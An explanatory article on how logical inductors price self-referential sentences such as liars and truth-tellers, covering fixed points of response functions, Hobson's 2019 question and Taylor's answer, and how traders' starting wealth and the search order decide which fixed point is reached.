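# How logical inductors handle self-fulfilling beliefs with several fixed points

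## What is a logical inductor, and how does it handle sentences about itself?

A logical inductor is a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them day by day, while a slower process of proof establishes which sentences are true. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) defined logical inductors and proved that a computer program can implement one. Because the inductor is itself a computation, the probability it gives a sentence on a given day is a mathematical fact, and it must also assign probabilities to sentences about such facts. Some of these sentences are self-fulfilling, meaning that a high probability makes them true and a low one makes them false. Either probability would turn out to be correct, so it is not obvious which one a logical inductor will arrive at.

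People can be uncertain about a mathematical fact even when they know how to calculate it. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) uses the example of the 10^100th digit of pi. Most people would give each of the ten possible digits a probability of about one tenth. The answer isn't random, because a known calculation determines it, but nobody has the computing power to finish that calculation.

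Standard probability theory doesn't allow uncertainty about provable statements. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. That is then a theorem, and every statement implies a theorem, so 1 + 1 = 2 implies it. A perfectly coherent reasoner must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, even before calculating it. The theory gives no guidance on what probabilities to assign before finishing a calculation.

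### The market

Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices. Each sentence has a share that pays one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A probability of 0.75 on day n means that anyone may buy or sell the share for 75 cents that day. A program called the deductive process runs in the background, listing the theorems of some fixed theory and never retracting one. The standard example lists, by day n, every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. Even a short theorem can have only very long proofs, so the market has to price it long before the deductive process lists it.

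A trader is a program that issues orders each day to buy and sell shares of sentences, in amounts that depend on the prices up to and including that day's. It must write out its strategy for day n in a time that grows no faster than some polynomial in n, so it can compute for longer as the days go by, but it cannot finish every long calculation.

Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. Until the theorem appears on the list on day t, the shares could still be worthless given what has been proved, so the trader could have lost 50 cents on each one. From day t onwards, every share is worth a dollar, so the trader gains 50 cents on each share it holds and on each new one it buys. Its possible losses never exceed about t/2 dollars, while its gains grow without limit. Garrabrant and colleagues say that a trader exploits the market if its possible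 net worth over all time is bounded below but not above. A net worth is possible if it results from some assignment of true and false that is consistent with the theorems listed so far.

Under this definition, a trader can profit from sentences that never get a proof. For example, a theory may prove that at least one of two sentences is true even though it can prove neither one individually. If one trades at 20 cents and the other at 30, buying ten shares of each costs five dollars in total, and the shares must be worth at least ten dollars.

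A logical inductor is any computable sequence of prices that meets the logical induction criterion, which forbids exploitation by any efficiently computable trader. As Levine (2026) puts it in *Math for AI safety*, a polynomial-time trader whose possible losses are bounded must not be able to make unbounded profit. Yuan points out that this weakens an old requirement on rational belief, that no bookmaker should be able to put together a set of bets on which the believer is sure to lose. The old requirement covers every bookmaker, even one who knows a theorem that the believer has not yet proved, whereas the criterion covers only traders with limited computing power. It also allows any loss that stays finite, so an inductor may misprice many sentences before its prices improve.

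A logical inductor cannot keep missing a pattern that a trader could detect. If it kept pricing "this digit is a 7" at 30 cents for ever more distant digits of pi, a trader could keep profiting by selling shares and waiting for the calculations to finish. The price therefore has to approach 10 cents, assuming no efficient method predicts the digits better than chance. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor exists for every deductive process, but the program they construct is so slow that they call it impractical.

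### Why trades must vary continuously with prices

When sentences mention prices, the most important restriction on traders is that the amount they buy or sell must be a continuous function of the prices. This means a small change in price produces only a small change in the order.

Logical inductors could not exist if the rules allowed traders to switch abruptly from buying to selling at a set price. Take a sentence that is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents, and a trader who buys one share at any price below 50 cents and sells one at any price from 50 cents up. If the price is 40 cents, the sentence is true, and the trader has paid 40 cents for a share worth a dollar. If the price is 60 cents, the sentence is false, and the trader has collected 60 cents for a share worth nothing. The trader makes at least 50 cents whatever the price, so with a new sentence of this kind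 every day, the trader could exploit any sequence of prices.

Continuity removes the difficulty, because a trader who buys at 40 cents and sells at 60 must do neither at some price in between. In a comment under Yuan's post, Oscar Cunningham explains that a trader with a threshold at 60% can't switch sides of the bet at exactly that point and has to shift gradually across some small interval. Garrabrant and colleagues read the continuity rule as a limit on precision. The trader sees the prices, but its behaviour is insensitive to price shifts of some small size.

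This puts the traders at little disadvantage, because they can make the interval as narrow as they like and shrink it from one day to the next.

### A sentence about its own price

So far the self-referential sentence has been in English. We can write it in arithmetic using the diagonal lemma, a standard tool of mathematical logic since Gödel. We first assign every formula a code number. The lemma guarantees that for any property F that the theory can express, there is a sentence S such that the theory proves "S is true if and only if the code number of S has property F".

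Let d(m) be the code of the sentence we get by taking the formula with code m and replacing its variable with the number m. This is a mechanical operation on numbers, so the theory can express it. Let b be the code of the formula "d(y) has property F". Replacing y with b gives the sentence "d(b) has property F", and by the definition of d, the number d(b) is the code of that same sentence.

For a logical inductor, the useful property is "the inductor's price on day n for the sentence with this code is below p". The theory can express this property because the inductor is a computation. Writing the sentence down isn't circular, because it requires only the inductor's source code, not the result of running it.

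This gives a liar sentence for each day n, true if and only if its own price on day n is below p. In ordinary logic, the liar ("this sentence is false") has no consistent truth value, but each of these sentences does, because its price on day n is a definite number that is either below p or not. The difficulty is choosing the price. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) say that logical inductors avoid the paradox because their beliefs can take values between true and false.

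"Logical Induction" (2016) proves, in its Paradox Resistance theorem, that for any rational p strictly between 0 and 1, the price on day n of the nth liar sentence with threshold p tends to p as n grows.

Let p be 0.8. If the price on day n is 0.7, the sentence is true, and a buyer gets a dollar for 70 cents. If the price is 0.9, the sentence is false, and a seller keeps the 90 cents. Suppose a trader buys a full share whenever the price is at least 1/n below 0.8, and buys less as the price rises from there, reaching nothing at 0.8. On day 100 it buys a full share at 0.79, and on day 10,000 at 0.7999. It waits for each purchase to pay out before making the next, so it never has more than one share at stake. If the price fell short of 0.8 by any fixed margin infinitely often, this trader would make more than 20 cents infinitely often. A trader that sells by the mirror-image rule would profit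 in the same way from prices that stay too high. The criterion rules out such unlimited profits, so 0.8 is the only possible limit.

The theorem concerns the price of the nth sentence on the nth day. The deductive process later computes what that price was and so proves or disproves the sentence, whose price then moves to 0 or 1.

On day n, the price might be slightly below 0.8, which makes the sentence true, or slightly above, which makes it false. A trader that could react to the difference would make large profits, but a continuous strategy places nearly the same order in both cases. An efficient trader also can't work out beforehand which side of 0.8 the price will fall on. If the price looked more than 80% likely to fall below 0.8, buying at about 0.8 would be profitable on average, and traders would buy. If it looked less than 80% likely, they would sell. The price settles where neither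 is worthwhile, so the sentence looks 80% likely to be true by any efficient test. By another of the 2016 theorems, the proportion of true sentences among the first n keeps returning arbitrarily close to 0.8, though the theorem does not guarantee that it settles there.

Garrabrant and colleagues offer a human parallel. A friend with a very precise brain scanner asks you how likely it is that, at 10 o'clock tomorrow, you will assign this same claim a probability below 80%. Becoming confident that the claim is true would make it false, and vice versa. The only comfortable probability is one so close to 80% that you can't tell whether the scanner will show it above or below.

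### Fixed points

A logically uncertain variable is a quantity fixed by a computation, such as the output of a program. A logical inductor assigns it an expected value before the result is known. For a quantity between 0 and 1, this expected value is the average of the prices of "the quantity exceeds 0", "the quantity exceeds 1/n" and so on up to "the quantity exceeds (n − 1)/n". A sentence corresponds to the special case of a variable that is 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false. The difference between that variable's expected value and the sentence's price approaches 0 as n grows.

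The diagonal lemma lets such a quantity depend on the inductor's own expectation of it. If the inductor expects x, the true value is f(x), where f is called the response function. A fixed point is a value x with f(x) = x, so expecting x makes x correct.

For the liar sentence with p = 0.8, f(x) is 1 when x is below 0.8 and 0 otherwise. It has no fixed point, because f only takes the values 0 and 1, and f(0) = 1 and f(1) = 0. It does have an almost fixed point, which is a point where f(x) − x is zero or jumps from one sign to the other. This happens at 0.8, where f(x) − x drops from about 0.2 to −0.8. The name fits because replacing the jump with a steep slope creates a true fixed point nearby. If f falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 between 0.79 and 0.8, the fixed point is at about 0.792, and it approaches 0.8 as the slope gets steeper. By Paradox Resistance, the price of the liar sentence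 tends to its only almost fixed point.

For continuous response functions, Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees a true one. In one dimension it states that every continuous function from the interval [0, 1] to itself has at least one fixed point, and the proof is short. At x = 0 the difference f(x) − x cannot be negative, and at x = 1 it cannot be positive. A continuous function that starts at or above zero and ends at or below it must equal zero somewhere. If f has a few jumps, the difference may leap over zero without touching it, and the place where it leaps is an almost fixed point. (Garrabrant and colleagues use the many-dimensional version in their price-setting algorithm, to find prices for many sentences at once.)

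Brouwer's theorem guarantees at least one fixed point, but there can be more, and the theorem gives no rule for choosing among them. The function f(x) = 3x² − 2x³ has fixed points at 0, 1/2 and 1. For f(x) = x, every number in the interval is a fixed point.

This gap doesn't appear with the liar sentence, which has only one candidate price, but it does appear if we reverse the inequality. The truth-teller sentence for day n says that its own price on day n is above 1/2, and the diagonal lemma also guarantees that this sentence exists. Its response function f(x) is 0 when x is at most 1/2, and 1 when x is above 1/2. The difference f(x) − x jumps from −1/2 to 1/2 at the midpoint, which makes 1/2 an almost fixed point, but f also has true fixed points at 0 and 1. The sentence is true if its price is 1 and false if its price is 0, so in both cases a share pays exactly what it costs, and a trader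 can't profit by buying or selling.

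## What did the 2019 question ask, and what does the criterion settle?

Donald Hobson asked about this problem on the forum LessWrong on 3 January 2019, in a short post called *Logical inductors in multistable situations*. He understood how an inductor handles liar sentences, but not what it does when several answers are stable. Jessica Taylor, who co-wrote "Logical Induction", answered him. Abram Demski later wrote about the same problem.

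### The cases

For each day n, let X_n be the logically uncertain variable whose true value is f(x), where x is the inductor's expectation of X_n on that day. Hobson compares such quantities to the sentence "this statement is true", which philosophers call the truth-teller. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses it to show that self-reference alone doesn't make a paradox. Unlike the liar, the truth-teller leads to no contradiction, whether we assume it is true or false.

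Hobson's first response function has almost fixed points at 0, 1/2 and 1, as the truth-teller's step function does. Next comes a similar function without the jump, such as the S-shaped curve f(x) = 3x² − 2x³. The third is f(x) = x, for which the inductor is right whatever it expects. (The step and the curve are examples that match Hobson's descriptions, not quotations.)

The post calls a point x "almost fixed" if, for every ε > 0, the infimum of f (its greatest lower bound) between x − ε and x is at most x, and the supremum (its least upper bound) between x and x + ε is at least x. A commenter correctly objected that the function equal to 1 until 0.5 and 0 afterwards, which is the response function of a liar sentence with p = 0.5, has no such point. Just to the left of 0.5 the function is always 1, so its infimum there is greater than 0.5. The definition allows upward jumps, like the truth-teller's,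 but not downward ones.

The reply was that 0.5 should count because f(x) − x goes from positive to negative there, and that for any sequence of continuous functions converging to f at every point, the functions have fixed points that converge to 0.5. Replacing the jump with ever steeper slopes gives one such sequence. The commenter agreed that this made more sense than the definition in the question.

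Hobson then asked whether the inductor's day-n expectation of X_n is the same for every logical inductor or depends on how the inductor is built, and whether it tends to a limit as n grows. Hobson also asked whether one value can attract the expectation more strongly than another, say 0.1 more than 0.83, and whether the expectation can be 0.6 if the smallest variation would force it to be 0.1.

The 2016 paper repeatedly proves that a market must behave in some way by showing that a trader could otherwise exploit it. This method seemed to be no help here, because no trader can profit from a value that makes itself correct.

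### Taylor's answer

Taylor replied that different logical inductors will give different probabilities, and that the criterion "does not require any answer in particular". A given deterministic algorithm still produces definite values, which are close to fixed points in the limit. Taylor gave no proof of either claim.

The criterion doesn't determine a unique value on any single day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on only finitely many days. We can therefore replace all of an inductor's prices on day 23 with 0.6 and still have an inductor. An expectation is an average of prices, so the new inductor's day-23 expectation of X_23 is 0.6, whatever f is. Using 0.2 instead gives another inductor with a different expectation. Uniqueness is therefore only worth asking about in the long run.

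Inductors can also disagree in the long run. Scott Garrabrant gives an example in *The set of logical inductors is not convex*. Any inductor A has liar sentences with p = 1/2, and A's prices for them tend to 1/2. Let T(n) be the time it takes to compute A's price for the nth sentence on day n. Let B be a second inductor, built by the method of the 2016 paper but protected against all traders whose running time is polynomial in T(n). These traders have time to compute A's price and check whether it is below 1/2, so they can tell whether the sentence is true. B's prices must therefore approach 1 on the true sentences and 0 on the false ones. B also meets the usual criterion, because these traders include all the ordinary polynomial-time ones. The two inductors' prices end up about 1/2 apart on every late sentence in the sequence.

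The average of inductors that disagree may not be an inductor, as Garrabrant's example shows, so averaging is not a reliable way to get a neutral answer. In the example, the average of the two inductors, A and B, is close to 3/4 on the true sentences and 1/4 on the false ones. A trader can buy near 3/4, sell near 1/4, wait for each sentence to resolve, and make about 25 cents on each trade.

This supports Taylor's first claim, but the situation isn't quite Hobson's. All the sentences are about A's prices, so B isn't reasoning about itself, and it does better only because its traders have more computing time. With the truth-teller, extra time gives a trader no advantage against a price of 0 or 1, because the share is worth exactly what it costs. Each inductor also has its own truth-teller, which refers to that inductor's price. If one inductor prices its truth-teller at 0 and another prices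 its own at 1, both are right and they don't disagree.

### Which values can traders rule out?

Hobson was right that no trader can profit from a fixed point, but traders can profit from other values, and this is enough to prove Taylor's second claim for every logical inductor. The proof below needs only one theorem from the 2016 paper, Expectation Recurring Unbiasedness, but it appears in neither that paper nor Taylor's answer.

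The theorem concerns a sequence of quantities, one per day, that a program can write down efficiently and whose values the theory determines. The quantities X_n qualify if a program can apply f to rational numbers. The inductor's error for a day is its expectation minus the true value. Each day has a weight between 0 and 1, which may depend continuously on the prices up to and including that day's. If the weights add up to infinity, the theorem guarantees that the weighted average of the errors keeps returning arbitrarily close to zero, though it may stray in between.

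Let e_n be the expectation of X_n on day n, so the error is e_n − f(e_n). Suppose f(x) is at least ε below x everywhere on an interval from a to b. A day gets weight 0 if e_n lies outside the interval and weight 1 if it lies well inside, with a short linear ramp at each end. The ramps make the weight continuous in the prices.

If e_n landed well inside the interval on infinitely many days, the weights would add up to infinity, so the theorem would apply. But the error is at least ε on every day with any weight, so the weighted average can never fall below ε. This contradicts the theorem, which requires the average to return to zero. So e_n can land well inside the interval on only finitely many days. The same argument works if f(x) is always at least ε above x.

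If f is continuous and f(x) is not equal to x, then x lies in the middle of some interval of this kind. The expectations therefore can't keep coming back arbitrarily close to x, so x is not a limit point of the sequence. Hence every limit point is a fixed point. The distance from e_n to the nearest fixed point also tends to zero, because if the expectations were at least some minimum distance from every fixed point on infinitely many days, they would have a limit point that is not a fixed point.

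If f has a few jumps, the argument also leaves the points where f(x) − x changes sign by a jump. (It can leave one other kind of point too, where f(x) − x approaches zero on one side of a jump without reaching it.)

On the curve f(x) = 3x² − 2x³, an expectation between 0.2 and 0.3 is at least 0.08 above the true value. A trader can bet on this by selling 1/n of a share in each of the sentences "X_n exceeds 0", "X_n exceeds 1/n" and so on. The bundle sells for exactly e_n and pays out X_n, rounded up to the next multiple of 1/n. Once n is large enough that the rounding doesn't matter, the trader makes about 8 cents or more on each bundle. If it waits for each result before selling again, it risks at most a dollar at a time, and its profits would grow without limit if the expectation kept returning to this range.

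The choice of weights matters because errors in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose the expectation alternated between 0.3 and 0.7. The true values would be 0.216 and 0.784, so the errors would be 0.084 and −0.084. With equal weights, the inductor would look unbiased even though it was wrong every day. Weighting only the days when the expectation is near 0.3 removes the cancellation.

### What this leaves in each case

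For a liar sentence with threshold p, f(x) > x when x < p, and f(x) < x when x ≥ p, so the argument rules out every limit point except p. (For sentences, the argument uses prices instead of expectations, along with the paper's corresponding theorem about prices.) A sequence in [0, 1] with only one limit point converges to it, so the prices converge to p, as the Paradox Resistance theorem states.

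For the truth-teller, f(x) is below x between 0 and 1/2 and above x between 1/2 and 1, so prices can settle only at 0, 1/2 or 1. A price of 0 makes the sentence false and a price of 1 makes it true, so both are exactly correct. Prices near 1/2 are each far from correct, since a price slightly above 1/2 makes the sentence true and any other price near 1/2 makes it false. To stay near 1/2, prices would have to fall on both sides of it in an order that no efficient trader could predict, as the liar's prices do around its threshold. The proportion of true sentences would also have to return repeatedly to about a half.

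When f(x) = x, the error is zero on every day, so the theorem holds whatever the expectations are. They could converge to any number in the interval, or never converge.

Even here, though, the criterion requires an inductor whose expectation stays near 0.5 to become nearly certain that the value itself is near 0.5. Suppose the inductor instead split its probability evenly between the values 0 and 1. Its expectation would be 0.5, so the true value would be 0.5 and "X_n exceeds 0.9" would be false, yet the price of a share in that sentence would be 50 cents. A trader could sell that share whenever the expectation was near 0.5, and profit each time.

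The criterion doesn't rank the candidates, so it doesn't make 0.1 a stronger attractor than 0.83. Suppose f(x) is 0.1 for x below 0.8 and 0.83 for x at or above 0.8. Most starting values then lead to 0.1, but the argument doesn't rule out 0.1, 0.83 or the jump at 0.8. An inductor that hovered around the jump would have to be at or above 0.8 about 96% of the time for the 0.83s and 0.1s to average 0.8.

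### Does the expectation tend to a limit?

If the argument leaves only one possible value, the expectation must converge to it. If it leaves several, nothing shown so far prevents the expectation from moving between them.

The 2016 paper does contain a convergence theorem, but it is about the price of one fixed sentence over time. Garrabrant and colleagues argue in a proof sketch that if the price kept falling below some level and then rising clearly above it, a trader could make unlimited profits at no risk by repeatedly buying shares at the low price and selling them at the high one. They prove a similar theorem for the expectation of a fixed quantity.

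Hobson's sequence has a new quantity every day, so a trader can't deliver a share of the day-5 truth-teller to somebody who wants the day-6 one. Suppose an inductor prices each new truth-teller at 0 on odd days and at 1 on even days. The day-5 sentence is then false and its price can stay at 0, while the day-6 sentence is true and its price can stay at 1. Each sentence's price converges, as the theorem requires, even though the starting prices of new sentences alternate forever. A trader who noticed the alternation couldn't profit from it, because every share would already be at its correct price.

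### Can the expectation stay at 0.6?

In Hobson's last case, f(0.6) = 0.6 and f(x) = 0.1 everywhere else. The argument rules out every limit point except 0.1 and 0.6. It can't rule out 0.6 because f(x) − x is zero there, even though it is about −0.5 at every other point nearby.

An inductor can have an expectation of exactly 0.6 on a single day, as the one with all its day-23 prices at 0.6 shows. Staying there is harder, because an expectation that narrowly misses 0.6 on either side is too high by about 0.5. These errors can't balance out, unlike those around a liar sentence's threshold, which have opposite signs. If the expectation came close to 0.6 on infinitely many days, the theorem would require the misses to fall, again and again, to a negligible share of those days. The inductor would have to hit 0.6 exactly on nearly all of them, at least over long stretches.

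Rounding makes it harder for the inductor to stay at 0.6. The inductor calculates its day-n expectation from n sentences of the form "X_n exceeds i/n". If it is certain on day 1,000 that the value is 0.6, it gives probability 1 to exactly 600 of the 1,000 sentences, and its expectation is 0.6. On day 1,001, the same certainty gives 601 out of 1,001, or about 0.6004, which makes the true value 0.1. Correct beliefs give an expectation of exactly 0.6 only when n is a multiple of 5. The criterion allows small pricing errors that fade over time, so rounding doesn't rule out staying at 0.6, but on four days out of five the inductor's prices would have to be wrong by just enough to cancel the rounding.

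## What decides which fixed point a particular inductor reaches?

Several prices may be fixed points, but the program that computes an inductor's prices has to output one of them. In the algorithm from "Logical Induction", the order in which the program tries prices and the amount of money each trader starts with determine which one it outputs. The logical induction criterion doesn't constrain either of these.

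### How the 2016 algorithm works

Each day, the algorithm pools many traders into one and then looks for prices at which the pooled trader can gain almost nothing.

Garrabrant and colleagues call the pooling routine TradingFirm. To list all efficient traders, it pairs every program with every polynomial and runs each program for only as many steps as its polynomial allows. A program that hasn't produced a valid order by then doesn't trade that day. On day n, TradingFirm includes the first n traders on the list.

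If the firm just added up their orders, a reckless trader's losses could cancel out a clever trader's gains. A second routine, Budgeter, therefore makes copies of each trader with budgets of one dollar, two dollars and so on. It keeps each copy's losses within its budget under every assignment of true and false that is consistent with the theorems listed so far. Suppose a copy with a two-dollar budget is already down $1.50 under one assignment, and its next order could lose another dollar there. If that is the worst case, Budgeter halves the whole order, so the copy can lose only its last 50 cents. A copy that has used up its budget under any assignment stops trading permanently.

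TradingFirm multiplies the orders of the kth trader's copy with budget b by 2^(−k−b) and adds up the results. These weights limit the copies' combined losses to two dollars. If some trader could exploit the market, its possible losses would stay within some budget, and the copy with that budget would place the same orders as the original. The firm would get a fixed fraction of that trader's unlimited gain, minus at most two dollars, so it would exploit the market too. The algorithm therefore only has to set prices that the firm can't exploit.

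The routine that sets the prices is called MarketMaker. For a single sentence, let T(x) be the firm's net demand at price x, meaning the number of shares it would buy, or minus the number it would sell. The price-adjustment map takes x to x + T(x), cut off at 0 and 1:

max(0, min(1, x + T(x)))

With many sentences, the map adjusts all the prices at once. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that adding a number of shares to a price is odd, but doing so serves their purpose. The map is continuous because the traders' strategies are, so Brouwer's theorem gives it a fixed point. At that point, the firm either doesn't trade a given sentence, buys it for a dollar or sells it for nothing, so it can't make a profit.

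Brouwer's theorem doesn't provide a way to find this point, and the prices there may be irrational. MarketMaker therefore searches by brute force, testing one finite list of rational prices after another against every assignment of true and false to the sentences the firm trades. It stops at the first list for which the trade on day n gains at most 2^(−n) dollars under every assignment. Over all days, the firm gains at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 dollar, so it can't exploit the market, and neither can any efficient trader.

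MarketMaker allows for a truth-teller being either true or false at a given price, without evaluating the response function f. A fixed point of its price-adjustment map is a price at which the firm can't profit from its own orders, and it need not be a fixed point of f. The two coincide if the firm's net demand at price x is f(x) − x for a continuous f, because the map is then f itself. In general, prices approach the fixed points of f only in the long run, because the logical induction criterion rules out other limits.

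### The order of the search

Suppose the firm trades only one sentence, and its net demand is x − 1/2, where x is the price in dollars. It buys when the price is above 50 cents and sells when it is below. The price-adjustment map is then 2x − 1/2, cut off at 0 and 1, and it has three fixed points. The firm sells half a share at a price of 0, doesn't trade at 1/2, and buys half a share at a price of 1.

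A trader can profit from a truth-teller by buying when its price is above 50 cents, since the sentence is then true, and selling when its price is below 50 cents, since it is then false. This strategy makes money at every price except 0, 1/2 and 1, the same three values that the criterion leaves open.

MarketMaker accepts any price that keeps the firm's gain within the day's limit. Up to day 4, any price qualifies, because the firm can never gain more than 1/16 of a dollar. By day 10, only prices within about 0.002 of 0, 1/2 or 1 qualify, and MarketMaker takes the first one it finds. A price list that leaves out a sentence gives it a price of 0, so a search that starts with the empty list stops at 0. If the search tries 1 first, it stops there. It could also stop at 1/2, but not every day, because all the truth-tellers would then be false and other traders would profit by selling them.

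Garrabrant and colleagues don't specify the order of the rational numbers or of the traders. They mention this because the running time depends heavily on both orders, but these orders can also determine whether a truth-teller is true.

### The traders' starting wealth

Taylor's answer to Hobson concerned the other detail. Taylor described the 2016 algorithm as depending on a measure over Turing machines, which gives each program a weight. In the algorithm, the weights come from the order in which traders are listed. The copies of the first trader can lose one dollar in total, those of the second 50 cents, those of the third 25 cents, and so on. Moving a trader up the list gives it more money at the start, and any computable order produces a logical inductor.

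A toy market with two traders shows how starting wealth can determine the price of a truth-teller. Each day's sentence pays out before the next day begins. Trader A always bets that the sentence is true, and trader B always bets that it is false. If A has wealth a and B has wealth b, then at price x, A buys a(1 − x) shares and B sells bx. These amounts are equal when x = a/(a + b), so the price is A's share of the total wealth.

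The sentence is true exactly when its price is above 1/2. Suppose A has three dollars and B has one. The price is 0.75, so the sentence is true. A has bought 0.75 shares at 75 cents each and gains about 19 cents, all of it from B, so the next day's price rises to 0.797. If A has one dollar and B has three, the reverse happens and the price falls. If they have two dollars each, the price is exactly 0.5, so the sentence is false and B gains 50 cents.

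| Starting wealth (A : B) | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 : 1 | 0.75 | 0.797 | 0.830 | 1 |
| 1 : 3 | 0.25 | 0.203 | 0.170 | 0 |
| 2 : 2 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.287 | 0 |

Moving one cent from B to A in the last case would raise the first price to 0.5025, and the price would then climb towards 1.

The price formula is a special case of a general result. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) studies bettors who stake the fraction of their wealth that makes it grow fastest in the long run, given their beliefs. It proves that the market price is the average of the bettors' beliefs, weighted by wealth. This still holds if all the bettors scale down their stakes by the same factor, as A and B do.

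In a market of this kind, starting wealth matters less and less over time if the event doesn't depend on the price. Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 bettors with equal wealth and fixed random beliefs, who bet 150 times on an event with a probability of 0.5. The price closely tracked how often the event had happened so far, because money moved from the inaccurate bettors to the accurate ones. With a truth-teller, however, the richer trader is right because it is richer, so the payouts increase its starting advantage.

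Predicting well doesn't determine the outcome either. Beygelzimer and colleagues measure a market's error on each event by ln(1/p), where p is the probability it gave to what happened. They prove that the market's total error exceeds the best bettor's by at most ln(1/w), where w is that bettor's share of the starting wealth. If A and B staked the full amounts, the loser would be ruined on the first day, and the market's total error would be ln(4/3), or about 0.29, whether A started with three dollars and B with one or the reverse. The two markets would predict equally well, though one would make every sentence true and the other every sentence false.

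A real inductor also has traders that exploit the self-fulfilling belief. Suppose we add a trader C that has one dollar and uses the strategy from the search example, buying x − 1/2 shares. With three dollars for A and one for B, the first price is 0.833 instead of 0.75, because C bets on the sentence being true. If C has eight dollars and its order is eight times as large, the firm can't profit at 0, 0.25 or 1. The traders' wealth thus determines which prices are possible, and the search order again determines which of them the inductor reaches. Payouts in a real inductor can also take a very long time, because the deductive process has to work out the inductor's own prices first.

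### Can one value attract more strongly than another?

The criterion doesn't rank the values it leaves open, but a particular algorithm may favour one of them.

In the search example, applying the price-adjustment map repeatedly to 0.6 gives 0.7, 0.9 and then 1, while starting from 0.4 gives 0.3, 0.1 and then 0. Nearby values move towards the attractive points, 0 and 1, and away from the repulsive point, 1/2. A market maker that adjusted its prices step by step would end at 1/2 only if it started exactly there. MarketMaker doesn't adjust prices step by step, so its search can stop at a repulsive point as easily as at an attractive one.

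Another way to measure a fixed point's strength is by the share of starting wealth splits that lead to it. Suppose the response function equals 0.1 for prices below 0.8 and 0.83 for prices of 0.8 or more. One trader values the quantity at 0.1 and the other at 0.83, and each trades in proportion to its wealth and to the gap between its valuation and the price. The price is then the wealth-weighted average of the two valuations. It reaches 0.8 only if the second trader has at least 96% of the money, and otherwise it falls towards 0.1. If we chose the split of wealth uniformly at random, the price would go to 0.1 about 96% of the time. In this market, 0.1 is the stronger attractor, but an algorithm that gave the second trader 97% of the money would still go to 0.83.

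### Inductors that predict each other

Self-fulfilling predictions also arise when several inductors play a game repeatedly and each one's best move depends on what it expects the others to do. Here too, the known result narrows the outcomes to a set but does not determine which one the inductors reach.

In a Nash equilibrium, the players choose independently, and none of them can gain by changing strategy alone. In a correlated equilibrium, their choices can also be linked. Suppose an umpire draws a combination of moves at random from a known distribution and privately tells each player only their own move. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying while the others obey. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each wants to go straight while the other swerves. An umpire could toss a coin to decide who goes straight. Both drivers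 would obey, because the one told to swerve would crash by going straight, and the other would have no reason to swerve.

Foster and Vohra (1997), in *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium*, considered players who forecast each other's moves and choose the best reply to their forecast. The forecasts are calibrated, meaning that moves given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. They proved that the frequencies of the combinations of moves approach the set of correlated equilibria. A player chooses a move only when it is the best reply to the forecast. Calibration implies that the frequencies of the opponent's moves on those rounds match the average forecast, and a move that is best against each forecast is also best against their average.

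The frequencies of play needn't settle on one correlated equilibrium. Foster and Vohra also proved that in almost every game, for each correlated equilibrium, some calibrated forecasting rule leads to it. Calibration therefore narrows long-run play to the correlated equilibria without determining which one is reached, roughly as the logical induction criterion narrows a single inductor's beliefs to the fixed points of its response function without determining which one.

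*Logical Inductors Converge to Correlated Equilibria (Kinda)*, a 2018 forum post, adapts this proof to logical inductors of similar strength. It assumes that, in the limit, an inductor's own move gives it no information about the others' moves. A commenter asked for a proof that this assumption ever holds in a non-trivial case, such as when the players are perfectly symmetric, but the post doesn't contain one.

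The assumption fails when one player is much stronger. Suppose a weak inductor wins if its coin differs from its opponent's, and gets a small reward if both show heads. The opponent can predict all the weak inductor's moves except rare random experiments. The weak inductor can almost never win, so it learns to play heads for the small reward. This isn't a correlated equilibrium, because the weak inductor would do better with tails if the opponent always plays heads.

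The post also sketches how traders' starting wealth could determine which equilibrium two inductors reach in Chicken. One inductor has a trader with a very large budget that makes swerving look bad on even days, and the other has a similar trader for odd days. The first inductor therefore goes straight on even days and the second on odd days, and each learns to swerve when the other goes straight. The pattern probably continues after the traders run out of money, since an inductor that tries going straight on the wrong day crashes. Apart from rare experiments, each inductor goes straight half the time and they never both do. This is a correlated equilibrium but not one of the game's three Nash equilibria. The post acknowledges that it has no proof that this would happen.

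### Is it worth working out?

Taylor thought it was possible to work out which measures lead to which fixed points, but said that this "doesn't seem very interesting". That seems right for the truth-teller, because the answer would depend largely on how somebody had numbered the programs, and the inductor ends up correct whether its price tends to 0 or to 1. Finding the answer would also be difficult. Sam Eisenstat says, in a comment under a post by Scott Garrabrant about decision-making, that the dynamics of logical inductors are hard to analyse precisely, so researchers often examine the worst case instead, such as a hostile trader with enough money.

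That post, *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017), also gives an example in which starting wealth matters. In Garrabrant's example, an agent can take either five dollars or ten, and it uses a logical inductor to estimate how good each choice would be. One trader starts with most of the money and trades in conditional contracts, which are bets that count only if a stated condition holds. Its trades keep the estimate for taking ten dollars near zero while the estimate for taking five stays accurate, so the agent takes five. The trader loses nothing, because its bets about five dollars are correct and its bets about ten don't count. It can therefore repeat this every day, and the agent keeps taking five dollars even though the inductor meets the criterion.

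Here the starting wealth costs the agent five dollars a day. Taylor's view is therefore less convincing when an inductor guides decisions and one stable set of beliefs leads to better results than another. Demski's later argument about learning addresses this situation.

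## Which fixed point should a reasoner choose, and can it learn to?

When a reasoner's beliefs affect what happens to it, some fixed points are better for it than others. In *When wishful thinking works*, Alex Mennen (2018) proposes that if several beliefs would each prove correct, the reasoner should hold the one with the highest expected utility (the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities). Mennen credits this rule to Scott Garrabrant.

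Mennen's example is a placebo that cures patients who believe it will work, even if they know it is a placebo. Expecting to recover and expecting to stay ill would both prove correct, so the patient may as well expect to recover.

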